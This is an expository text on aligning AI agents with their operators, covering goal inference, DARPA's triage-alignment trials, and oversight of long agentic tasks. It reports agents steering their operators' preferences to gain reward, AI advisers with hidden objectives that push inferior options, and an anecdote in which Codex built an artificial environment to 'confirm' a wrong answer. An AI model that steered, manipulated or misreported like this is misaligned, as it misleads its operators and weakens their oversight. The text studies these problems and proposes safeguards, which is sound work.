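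An agent can't infer an operator's goal from behaviour alone, because any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. A dispatcher who switches off V208 may want to protect the line and be acting sensibly, or may want to keep the area supplied and be making a mistake. Observing more behaviour doesn't settle which is true if nobody knows how rational the dispatcher is. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. The agent also needs assumptions about what people want or how they make mistakes.

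The proof rules out learning goals from behaviour with no assumptions, but a grid company has some reasonable ones. It knows the dispatchers' duties, can ask them what they were trying to do, and can watch them pursue known goals on a simulator. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) shows how to build further assumptions into the calculation by allowing for plans that people carry out wrongly or don't think through far enough. The agent also only needs to distinguish between goals that call for different help. The assumptions can still be wrong, because a dispatcher may behave differently on a simulator, where nobody loses power, and may not remember exactly what they intended.

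### Shaping the preferences the agent is meant to learn

An agent can also change what the operator wants, which is the subject of *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). If designers reward an agent whenever the operator accepts its plans, the agent can get more reward by finding better plans or by getting the operator used to the plans it already produces. For example, it might always list switching solutions first and describe changes in generation as slow. After a year, dispatchers might prefer switching, and the agent's model of them would correctly record that preference.

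Assistance games don't remove this problem, because they usually treat the operator's objective as fixed. An agent that can change the objective needs a rule for which version to pursue, and it can't learn that rule by observing the operator.

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes safeguards for assistants in virtual and augmented reality that would also suit a control room. The assistant should make its intentions and limits clear, adjust its support as the person develops, and let them endorse, contest or override what it does. These safeguards protect people from influence they notice and dislike, but are weaker against influence that has already worked, because an operator who now shares the assistant's preference has no reason to override it.

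It would be impossible, and undesirable, for an agent to avoid all influence on an operator's preferences. If a dispatcher changes their preference because the agent showed them that changes in generation take longer than they thought, they have a good reason for the change. The influence is more suspect if the new preference would disappear once the dispatcher saw the options in a different order or learned what the agent had left out.

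A grid company could test for this by asking dispatchers to rank sample outcomes before it deploys the agent, and again a year later without the agent's help. It should also judge the agent by results that the agent can't influence through persuasion, such as overloads and lost supply, and not only by how often dispatchers accept its plans.

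## Matching the agent's choices to the operator's values

Some decisions have no agreed right answer to judge an agent by, because competent people with the same facts would choose differently. Two medics with one stretcher may disagree about whom to evacuate without either making a mistake. An agent making such a decision has to follow somebody's priorities, and it could copy its operator's.

The US defence research agency DARPA set out to test this idea on battlefield triage in a programme called In the Moment. DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes difficult decisions as ones that have no right answer, divide trusted experts, and involve time pressure, uncertainty and conflicting values. Researchers in the programme measure how a person makes such decisions and steer an AI towards deciding the same way. They then calculate an alignment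 score, which measures how closely the AI's choices match the person's, and test whether a higher score makes the person more willing to delegate. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), by the programme's manager, Matt Turek, defines trust as this willingness to delegate. The experiments also asked people to rate their trust, which is closer to the usual meaning of trust as an attitude.

DARPA borrowed the approach from medical imaging. When radiologists disagree about the edge of an organ, researchers check whether a program's outline falls within the range of the experts' outlines. But an organ has one real edge, so the differences between radiologists are mostly error. Medics may also differ because they hold different values, and the range of their choices may include some that nobody should copy.

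### The four triage attributes

The programme calls the traits that lead experts to choose differently "decision-maker attributes". McVay, de Visser and colleagues tested four of these attributes in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, an undated set of slides from the evaluation team.

| Attribute | What it measures | A choice that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
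| Merit focus | How far a medic prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for what happened | Treating the victim of an attack before the injured attacker |
| Affiliation focus | How far a medic prioritises patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit | Treating a soldier from the same unit before a stranger |
| Personal safety | How far a medic puts their own safety first when there is danger | Waiting for the shooting to stop before going to a casualty |
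| Search or stay | How far a medic prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones | Leaving a patient to check the next building |

### Measuring what a person tends to do

*Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of the programme's teams measured two other attributes: saving as many lives as possible, and favouring patients likely to function well afterwards. Participants worked through short scenarios, each with a hard choice related to one attribute.

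An average of these choices would hide how consistent a person is. A medic who always takes a middle course can have the same average as one who alternates between extremes. Cohn and colleagues therefore turned each person's choices into a probability distribution and compared it with the AI's, using a measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

divergence = ½ × D(P, M) + ½ × D(Q, M)

D(P, M) = Σ P × log₂(P / M)

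Here P is the person's distribution, Q is the AI's, and M is the average of the two. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose the alignment score is 1 minus the divergence, and a medic takes the option that saves the most lives in 80% of cases. An AI that takes that option in 50% of cases scores 0.93, and one that takes it in only 20% still scores 0.72, so the score is not the percentage of cases in which the AI and the medic agree. An AI that takes it in 80% of cases scores 1, but it could disagree with the medic in 40% of all cases if the two make their exceptions in different ones.

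Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 scenarios per person. Their first trial of trust used about 12 per attribute, and the next used six. To learn more from so few answers, they later collected choices from a separate group of people and estimated how likely each choice was at each level of an attribute. They could then use a new person's choices to infer that person's level of each attribute, much as in goal inference.

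The scoring method matters a lot. When the researchers represented a person by a single number, scores usually fell between 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI decisions they had designed to match perfectly.

### How an aligned system chooses

Kitware, a software company, built some of the programme's AI systems. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version that steers a language model with prompts. One prompt defines an attribute and tells the model to show a high level of it, and another asks for a low level. The system collects five answers with each prompt. If the target is high, each answer from the high prompt counts as a vote for the option it picks, and each answer from the low prompt counts as a vote against. An option with four votes for and two against would score 2 and beat one with one vote for and three against.

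Without steering, the best model, Llama 2 13B, matched the target in about half of its answers. With steering, it matched 83% of the time for high targets and 86% for low ones. The scenarios were written to make it obvious which answer showed which attribute, so this tests whether a model can follow a stated value more than whether it can apply one to a hard case. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a model steered towards rewarding moral merit first treated someone who had tried to stop a thief, then the thief.

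Kitware's later method, which Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe, no longer lets the language model choose. The model sees the definition of an attribute and five similar scenarios with scores, writes down its reasoning, and scores every option from 0 to 1. It does this for each attribute. A formula then picks the option with the smallest distance from the target:

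distance = √( Σ (option's score − target)² )

Suppose a crash has equally injured a colleague from the medic's unit, who caused it, and a blameless stranger. One medic has a target of 0.8 for merit focus and 0.3 for affiliation focus, and another has targets of 0.2 and 0.7.

| Option | Merit score | Affiliation score | Distance for medic at 0.8, 0.3 | Distance for medic at 0.2, 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
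| Treat the stranger first | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Treat the colleague first | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The system would treat the stranger first when working for one medic and the colleague first when working for the other. It uses the same scores for both medics, so switching to a new operator only requires a new target, and anyone who doubts a choice can look up the scores behind it.

The formula can misrepresent people, though. For example, a medic who favours the blameless patient about half the time might have a merit focus target of 0.5. On merit alone, the stranger is 0.4 away from that target and the colleague 0.3, so the system would treat the colleague first every time, even though the medic's own choices vary. The distance also covers only the attributes in the target, so medical urgency has no effect unless designers add it or remove unacceptable options first.

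Adams and colleagues tested the method on chatbot replies, not on triage. With the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3, the method picked the reply closest to the target 59% of the time for moral questions and 68% for ordinary requests, compared with about 50% for guessing. Prompting alone reached 55% and 57%. The method also did poorly on targets that called for low scores, because the models' training favours replies that score high on these attributes. Newer models would probably do better, but giving a system a detailed profile doesn't guarantee that the system will follow it.

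The system in *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage* instead retrieves earlier triage decisions that fit both the patient and the profile, then adapts them to the new case.

### Whether the score predicts trust and delegation

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and reported results for 64. Participants answered scenarios that measured their attributes, then reviewed the decisions of AI systems steered close to their profile, steered far from it, or not steered (the baseline).

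| Measure | Result | Data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation of alignment with trust, one attribute | 0.22 | 63 people, 189 ratings |
| Correlation of alignment with trust, several attributes | 0.23 | 64 people, 256 ratings |
| Odds ratio for preferring to delegate to the aligned system | 2.75 | 256 choices |
| Aligned system chosen over the baseline | 85% | Forced choices |

A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22² ≈ 0.05). Each extra unit of alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system by 2.75 (the odds ratio), which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. The practical importance of this effect depends on how widely alignment scores vary.

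The 85% is compatible with such weak correlations because the two measure different things. Ratings depend partly on how generous a person is with high marks, for example, while a forced choice between two systems removes most of that noise. But participants in a forced choice cannot keep the decision for themselves, as a real medic could. DARPA had planned to include a human triage professional for comparison, but McVay and colleagues present comparisons only between AI systems.

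*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article on high-stakes decisions such as medical triage, has the same finding in its title. It may describe the same experiment, so the two may not be independent evidence.

Earlier trials were less successful. In the first that Cohn and colleagues describe, with 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute. The researchers then shortened the scenarios and added estimates of injury severity. In the trial that followed, alignment predicted trust for saving the most lives but not for quality of life. When they recalculated the scores with the new calibration method, alignment predicted trust for both. The new scores may well be better, but trying another method after a disappointing result also makes a chance finding more likely.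 The slides are more convincing because they cover different attributes and aren't simply a rescoring of that trial.

People without expertise also trust an agent more when its choices match their own. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, gave triage scenarios to 263 civilians with no medical training. Each participant then saw an artificial decision-maker make either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario. Agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The correlation was 0.22 among 45 people recruited through Amazon's MTurk and 0.15 among 218 from Reddit, close to the figures for military medics. These civilians were unlikely to be recognising good triage, so the medics' trust may not be evidence that they recognised it.

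Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped most when the AI agreed with the participant, but in their estimates, leaving out the explanation lowered trust less when the two agreed than when they disagreed. Neither this difference nor the overall effect of leaving out the explanation was statistically significant.

### Virtual reality and cyber defence

People may not act as they answer in a text scenario, so McVay and colleagues also put participants in an open virtual-reality simulation, where they could move around and treat casualties as they chose. The attribute scores predicted the order in which people treated patients, whom they evacuated, how they tagged casualties, and how proximity and a sudden threat affected them. This is encouraging, although the slides give no effect sizes. The result supports only the claim that the profile describes the person, and an AI that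 follows an accurate profile could still make bad decisions.

British researchers used the programme's tools in trials at Colchester and Brize Norton in October 2025. According to *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, from the UK's defence science laboratory (Dstl), participants first answered desktop scenarios and then worked in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities either matched theirs or did not, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl has described the design but not the results. Hiding the AI separates the effect of matching priorities from people's opinions about machines, but operators normally know they are dealing with an agent, and knowing this could make the effect smaller or larger.

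DARPA originally planned a second phase on mass-casualty events, but Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a phase that began in April 2025 and extends the work to cyber defence, where competing priorities include keeping data confidential and accurate and keeping systems available. For example, disconnecting a hospital server that may be leaking records protects confidentiality but leaves doctors without the records. Kitware's system now also predicts which attributes are relevant to each decision, and the company is testing agents in simulated networks. Kitware has described these methods but has given no results for cyber defence.

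According to McVay and colleagues' slides, the goal for this phase was to raise the preference for aligned systems over baseline ones from 60% to 85%. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) instead describes 85% as the share of decisions that people delegate to AI. That is a much stronger claim, because someone could prefer the aligned system every time and still not delegate any decisions to it.

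### Whether an agent that resembles its operator decides better

Operators can have good reason to prefer an agent that chooses as they do. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* points out that trusting verdicts that fit one's beliefs may be motivated reasoning but can also be a rational use of information. A skilled medic has reason to doubt an agent that keeps choosing differently, but the same reasoning will lead an unskilled medic to doubt an agent that chooses better.

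Operators can also trust an agent too much. In both experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, people identified threats in a simulation and could change their answers after hearing a robot's advice. The advice was random, and it reduced their accuracy by about 20%.

Copying a person's choices also copies their mistakes. If a medic leaves a patient with internal bleeding until last, Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that the choice alone can't show whether the medic gave others priority or missed the bleeding. The agent should correct the medic's facts but follow the medic's priorities, so it should first point out the bleeding. Cohn and colleagues added injury estimates to their scenarios, which makes differences between people's answers more likely to reflect values because everyone has the same estimates.

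An aligned agent is a poor source of second opinions on questions of value. Its designers made it agree with the operator, so an operator who becomes more confident because it agrees is making much the same error as someone who counts the same evidence twice.

There is a good argument for measuring alignment even if it never increases trust. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can either delegate a decision or spend attention understanding it. In a simplified version, the person loses the square of the distance between the action taken and their ideal one. Suppose understanding the problem takes effort equivalent to a loss of 4, and the AI's priorities put its action 3 units from the ideal. The person loses 9 by delegating, so they should decide for themselves. But if they believe the gap is only 1, they will delegate, expecting to lose 1, and lose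 9. With an accurate alignment score, they would have known the gap was too large to delegate. The participants in Cohn and colleagues' trials never saw their scores, so those trials can't show whether people would use a score this way.

### Individual profiles or common standards

When DARPA announced the programme, Turek argued that fixed, one-size-fits-all risk values won't work in combat because situations and commanders' wishes change quickly. *From Talk to Triage* argues more broadly that early alignment research looked for a static set of universal values without settling whose values an AI should follow. It proposes systems that people can align to a particular domain, task and user.

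A common standard isn't neutral either, since somebody has to choose it. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that vendors limit what their systems can recommend partly to avoid legal liability and reputational damage. Organisations may then hand their most contentious decisions to these systems, because ruling out some options lets them avoid an argument. Over time they may lose the ability to settle such arguments themselves. An operator who has to answer for a decision can also fairly expect it to reflect priorities they can defend.

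But patients don't choose their medic. If each medic's agent follows that medic's personal profile, two people with the same injuries can get different treatment depending on who is on duty. That already happens without AI, but an agent could apply one medic's leanings to far more patients.

Some of these leanings also conflict with medical ethics or law. Affiliation focus measures how far a medic favours their own group, and merit focus measures how far they value patients by their past actions. Hu and colleagues, whose work was part of the same programme, describe favouring one's own group as a lack of fairness, and their definition of fairness also rules out valuing patients by their past actions. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, so an agent that treated a lightly wounded colleague before a dying enemy would break it. Dstl's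 question about affiliation concerns patients with comparable injuries, where urgency doesn't determine who should go first.

Language models offer little protection against this, because designers can steer them either way. One of the triage prompts in *DecisionFlow* (2025) tells a model to consider only medical need, while another lets it withhold resources from people injured through wrongdoing or neglect.

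Cohn and colleagues warn that an agent matched to a medic who focuses strongly on quality of life could give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. They want personal profiles to complement official doctrine without overriding it.

The programme's main test also leaves out most of the people the decisions affect. Medics are asked whom they would delegate to, whereas *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* also considers casualties, commanders and civilians. Patients might object to a personal profile that a medic likes. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants mentioned freedom from bias more often when describing autonomous programs than when describing human decision-makers. An agent that favours its operator's unit would not meet that expectation.

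The two approaches can work together if designers first remove every option that breaks the law or official doctrine, then choose the remaining option closest to the operator's profile. If the stranger in the crash were more badly hurt than the colleague, only one option would remain, and both medics' agents would treat the stranger first.

Designers also don't have to copy every attribute they measure. The search or stay attribute reflects a judgement about an uncertain situation, so matching the medic is fairly easy to defend. Medics have some claim to decide how much danger they accept themselves, but less to decide it for others. Affiliation focus seems more useful to report to medics than to copy, since a medic who learns that they favour their own unit can watch for it. In a control room, the company should decide how much damage to equipment it will risk to keep customers supplied,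 because that shouldn't depend on who is on shift.

The case for using an individual profile is strongest when the profile describes the person who will live with the result. For example, one of McVay and colleagues' ideas for future work is an aid that acts as a patient's advocate and brings the patient's own priorities for life and treatment into medical decisions.

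## Agents that carry out long tasks under an operator's direction

A triage agent that recommends whom to treat first presents each choice to the medic. An agent that spends an hour analysing data or writing software makes many choices the operator doesn't see before it returns a finished product. The operator can check whether the code runs and the sums add up, but these checks won't reveal a choice between two sound methods, because neither method is an error.

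These agents are useful. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* describes a 2025 experiment in which 20 programmers solved tasks with an agent and with GitHub Copilot, an assistant they already knew well. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot. Successful programmers spent about half as much active time with the agent as with Copilot.

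The operator also sees less of how the work gets done. Claude now writes roughly 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), the company says nobody keeps a complete mental model of that code. One proposed change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

### The coin-flip trial

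According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a trial Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action causes.

The participants analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. They had to recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4% but had not defined productivity. Each participant worked with Claude Code for roughly an hour and faced five open decisions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists these decisions with both options for each.

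| Decision | One option | The other option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Change over time in enrolled farms against change in the others | Direct comparison, adjusted for differences between farms |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production, so large farms count more |
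| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

For every participant and every decision, a coin flip set which option the agent favoured. A hidden instruction told the agent to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The researchers then calculated

effect of the lean = P(chose A | agent favoured A) − P(chose A | agent favoured B)

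On the four analytical decisions, people chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The agent's effect on their choices, which would be zero if they had ignored it, was 72 percentage points (p < 0.001).

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side in 77% of decisions. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent then disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed. No one guessed that the agent's preferences were assigned, and participants who always followed the agent's preferences were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

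Afterwards, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. This doesn't prove that the rest had forgotten the agent's part, because people explaining why they chose a method normally give the reason without saying where they heard it. But a manager reading those justifications would have learned little about the agent's influence on the analysis.

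The agent probably improved the parts of the work that had right answers. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. Only 11 people worked without AI, and they chose to, so they may have differed from the other 50 in skill or care.

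### The recommendation and the limits of the trial

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, estimated at 17 points (p = 0.069). That isn't significant by the usual standard, so the true effect could be zero or considerable. Each person made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the researchers had much less data on recommendations. The question was also less open by then, because participants had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold. They could also avoid both options by recommending a one-year trial of the service.

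The earlier choices did much to determine the recommendation. Each one could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to another Chinese report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). From the agent's leanings on the four analytical decisions alone, the researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but it suggests that someone who controls the intermediate steps can influence the conclusion with little need to argue about it.

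The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis because they like its result, and it is less effective when done late. Choosing a convenient analysis could not explain an effect of 72 points, but the late registration would matter more for the borderline results.

The task limits the findings more than the timing does. The trial used one problem with synthetic data, and the participants understood the statistics but were new to farming. A dispatcher working on their own grid would have more existing views to defend. Nearly a third of the participants had two years' experience or less in analysis, although experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how far people followed the agent.

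Unlike most agents, this one also had instructions to take a side. An agent without such instructions still chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so it had preferences too, though it might argue for them less insistently.

### Whether the analysts were wrong to follow

Research on reliance normally counts how often people accept wrong advice and reject right advice. Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that these measures need a correct answer. The trial had two defensible options and no single correct answer, so nobody in it relied on the agent too much in the usual sense.

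The participants arguably behaved sensibly. If an analyst thinks two options are equally likely to suit the problem, and believes that the agent favours the better option 70% of the time, choosing the agent's option is reasonable. In the trial, the agent's preference carried no information because it was set by a coin flip, but the participants couldn't have known that. They also heard honest arguments, and people accept a sound argument from a competent colleague when the question is evenly balanced and they have little time to look further.

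However, participants often heard a sound argument for only one side of an evenly balanced question. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and participants often didn't ask. Some of the decisions also involved values. For example, weighting farms by production gives large farms more influence over the result, and the board might have had a view on that if anyone had raised it.

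The defence also treats each decision separately, but the effects add up across decisions. Suppose the cooperative hired three analysts to get independent opinions, and all three used the same agent with its normal preferences. Their agreement would look like confirmation, but much of it would come from the shared agent, so the cooperative would again be double-counting. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus. In a post about its early-2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic similarly suggests that AI's analytical choices could shape what whole fields believe.

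*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) gave coding agents a negative prior belief about immigration and had them analyse whether immigration reduces support for social policy. The belief changed which methods the agents chose, but their average estimate barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. A general belief may therefore affect the result less than a preference for particular methods, which is what the coin flip assigned.

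That trial was a mild case in one respect, because neither option was worse than the other. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. Two of the three advisers had a hidden objective of promoting an inferior option. They raised the odds that participants preferred that option roughly five- to eightfold, yet between 76% and 87% of participants called them helpful. Even if operators say they are satisfied with an agent, their organisation can't conclude that it isn't steering them.

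### Who plans and who executes

Most of the large-scale data on how people direct long tasks comes from Anthropic, which sells the product it is studying. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each session and listed the meaningful decisions in it. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but 20% of execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction led to about ten actions and 2,400 words of output.

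This division of work shows who made each decision but not who influenced it, so it may look healthier than it is. A participant in the coin-flip trial who agreed to weight every farm equally, after hearing only the agent's argument for doing so, might well be counted as having made a planning decision. Planning and execution are also hard to separate in data analysis, where a weighting rule may be one line of code and still change the recommendation.

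Users who knew their subject got more from the agent. The model rated each user's expertise on the particular task, so an accountant who has never programmed can still be rated an expert on a script that reconciles accounts.

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success with hard evidence, such as passing tests | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
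| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

In expert sessions, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five in novice sessions. Most of the gain in success came between the novice and intermediate levels. Occupation mattered little. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs met the strictest measure of success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs.

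These are correlations, and part of the link between expertise and success may come from how they were measured. The model rated both from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went smoothly could therefore make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, but that doesn't remove this problem. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the results afterwards.

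A small study gives another reason to distrust task completion as a measure. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 working professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task down and examined the agent's output, but finished less of the test.

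Expertise seems to have protected people in that study but not in the coin-flip trial. This is probably because experts can recognise an invalid solution, but a defensible choice contains no error for them to recognise, so they would have to ask what else the agent could have done.

### What experienced users approve and interrupt

As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer of its actions individually. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

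Anthropic interprets both figures to mean that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The figures fit that interpretation, but people who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and the interruption rate doesn't measure whether they caught the errors that mattered. Even experienced users let more than 90% of steps run without interrupting.

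Among requests that developers sent through Anthropic's API, 87% of actions in simple tasks had some human oversight, compared with 67% in complex ones. In Claude Code, Claude partly made up for this lower oversight by stopping to ask more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. The offers of a choice come closest to what the coin-flip trial lacked.

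### Agreeing on a plan first

Operators can settle many choices before the agent starts. If the cooperative's board had defined productivity, the first decision in the trial would have been unnecessary. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's data team prepared its own analytics agent this way by writing down the company's definitions and standard methods, including what "weekly active users" means. The agent's accuracy rose from 21% to more than 95%. The team was reporting on its own system, and its questions had right answers, but the same preparation would also settle some choices that have no right answer.

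Reviewing a plan also takes less time than reviewing a finished product. John Horton and Peyman Shahidi found that grouping tasks, with human input at the start and the end, was the most efficient arrangement, according to MIT IDE, MIT's digital economy research group. But an operator who sees only the start and the end will miss any choice that comes up in between.

An operator who reads the agent's plan before forming their own view may simply adopt it, as most participants in the trial adopted the agent's preferences. KIberblick recommends writing down one's own leaning before asking the agent. Earlier experiments on answering first had mixed results, but they used questions with right answers. On an open question, a short note at least lets the operator check later whether they changed their mind and why.

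### Listing the open decisions

A decision log records each choice that could reasonably have gone another way, with the alternative and its effect on the result. Suppose the cooperative's analysis estimates a gain of 5.0%. With invented figures, its log might look like this:

| Agent's choice | Alternative | Estimate with the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 2.4% |
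| Change over time | Adjusted direct comparison | 5.8% |
| Enrolled farms | Full membership | 3.3% |
| Equal weights | Weights by production | 4.7% |

An analyst with ten minutes should review the first and third rows. The first alternative puts the gain below the board's threshold and the third puts it inside the 3–4% range, while the other two leave the recommendation unchanged. Changing one choice at a time can miss the effects of changing several together, but four choices with two options each make only 16 versions, so an agent could run them all and report how many pass the threshold.

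Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the expert's view first, but their trial didn't test either idea. The closest evidence is the experiment on reporting illegal posts, where arguments for and against several laws helped people correct the AI's errors. Turner thinks a carefully written file of standing instructions can get an agent to state its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Before putting his name on an analysis, he also wants to be able to say how the conclusions would change under the alternatives.

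Scientists want similar records. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from the American AI institute Ai2, draws on interviews with 17 scientists in 2026. It says that someone who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether others can reproduce the results. A complete record could run to thousands of words. It is useful for an investigation, but the operator also needs a short list of the choices that change the results.

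### Checkpoints and the burden of approvals

At a checkpoint, the agent stops until the operator agrees. Operators quickly tire of checkpoints before every action. A typical Claude Code session has about 40 actions, ten for each of four instructions. At ten seconds each, approvals would take nearly seven minutes, almost all of it spent on harmless steps. After approving dozens of these, an operator has little reason to read the next one.

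Restricting checkpoints to irreversible steps removes most of the operator's approval work. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a blog post on the earlier usage study, reports that only about 0.8% of the actions in that study were irreversible. If the same share held in a typical session, the operator would have to approve about one action every three sessions and could spend several minutes on it.

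Anthropic argues against rules that require approval for every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company benefits if its agent needs fewer interruptions, but the arithmetic supports its argument. There is also some evidence for a few well-chosen pauses. MIT IDE mentions research by Renee Gosline in which well-placed friction improved results with little loss of efficiency.

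Such checkpoints would have caught nothing in the coin-flip trial, because an analyst could reverse any analytical choice before the board acted, for example by rerunning the numbers with a different weighting. But people don't reverse a choice they never thought about, so long analytical tasks need a second trigger that stops the agent when a choice would change the recommendation, even if the operator could undo it later. On a power grid, the agent would stop before opening a line, and also when its proposed remedy depends on an assumption about which power station has failed.

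### Summaries that an operator can check

By the end of a long task, the operator depends mostly on the agent's own account of it. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, software engineer Luu describes a case where this went badly. Luu had asked OpenAI's Codex to find the change that introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, which showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to produce the failure.

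This is one anecdote about a 2025 model, and Luu still found that the agent saved a lot of time because its next answer was correct. But the video came from the same source as the original claim, so it added much less evidence than it seemed to. Operators can check a summary more easily if it includes what they need to repeat a result in the real environment, such as the exact command and data, and separates what the agent tested from what it assumed.

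Checking a few steps at random can easily miss an error. If one of 40 steps is wrong and the operator repeats ten of them, the chance of finding it is only 25%. The agent's summary should therefore start with the steps on which the conclusion depends most. The agent shouldn't choose those steps alone, because it may leave out an assumption it never checked. If the operator and the agent agreed on a plan at the start, the operator can compare the summary with it and ask about anything missing.

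## How fit between agent and operator is measured

To learn whether an agent suits its operators, an organisation has to start testing before design begins and continue for as long as the agent is in use. An operator who checks one summary learns only whether that summary is sound.

### Task analysis before design

Cognitive task analysis is a group of methods for finding out what a job demands of a person's attention, memory and judgement. Analysts watch people work and interview them about real incidents. They ask what the person noticed first, what they took it to mean, which options they considered and what would have changed their mind. The result describes the job as people do it, which may differ a lot from the procedures manual.

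Hierarchical task analysis is simpler and breaks a goal into sub-goals and steps. *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (SafeTeam Consortium, 2023), from a European aviation project, uses it in a method for designers with little training in human factors. The designers describe the existing system and its tasks, decide how to divide the work between people and machine, and then look for risks in the proposed design. The consortium recommends more complete methods for organisations with the expertise.

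For the Czech dispatchers on 4 July 2025, one sub-goal was to find out which power stations had stopped producing. Testers can therefore measure how long a dispatcher takes to identify those stations. Without analysing sub-goals, testers could easily end up measuring whether dispatchers like the display.

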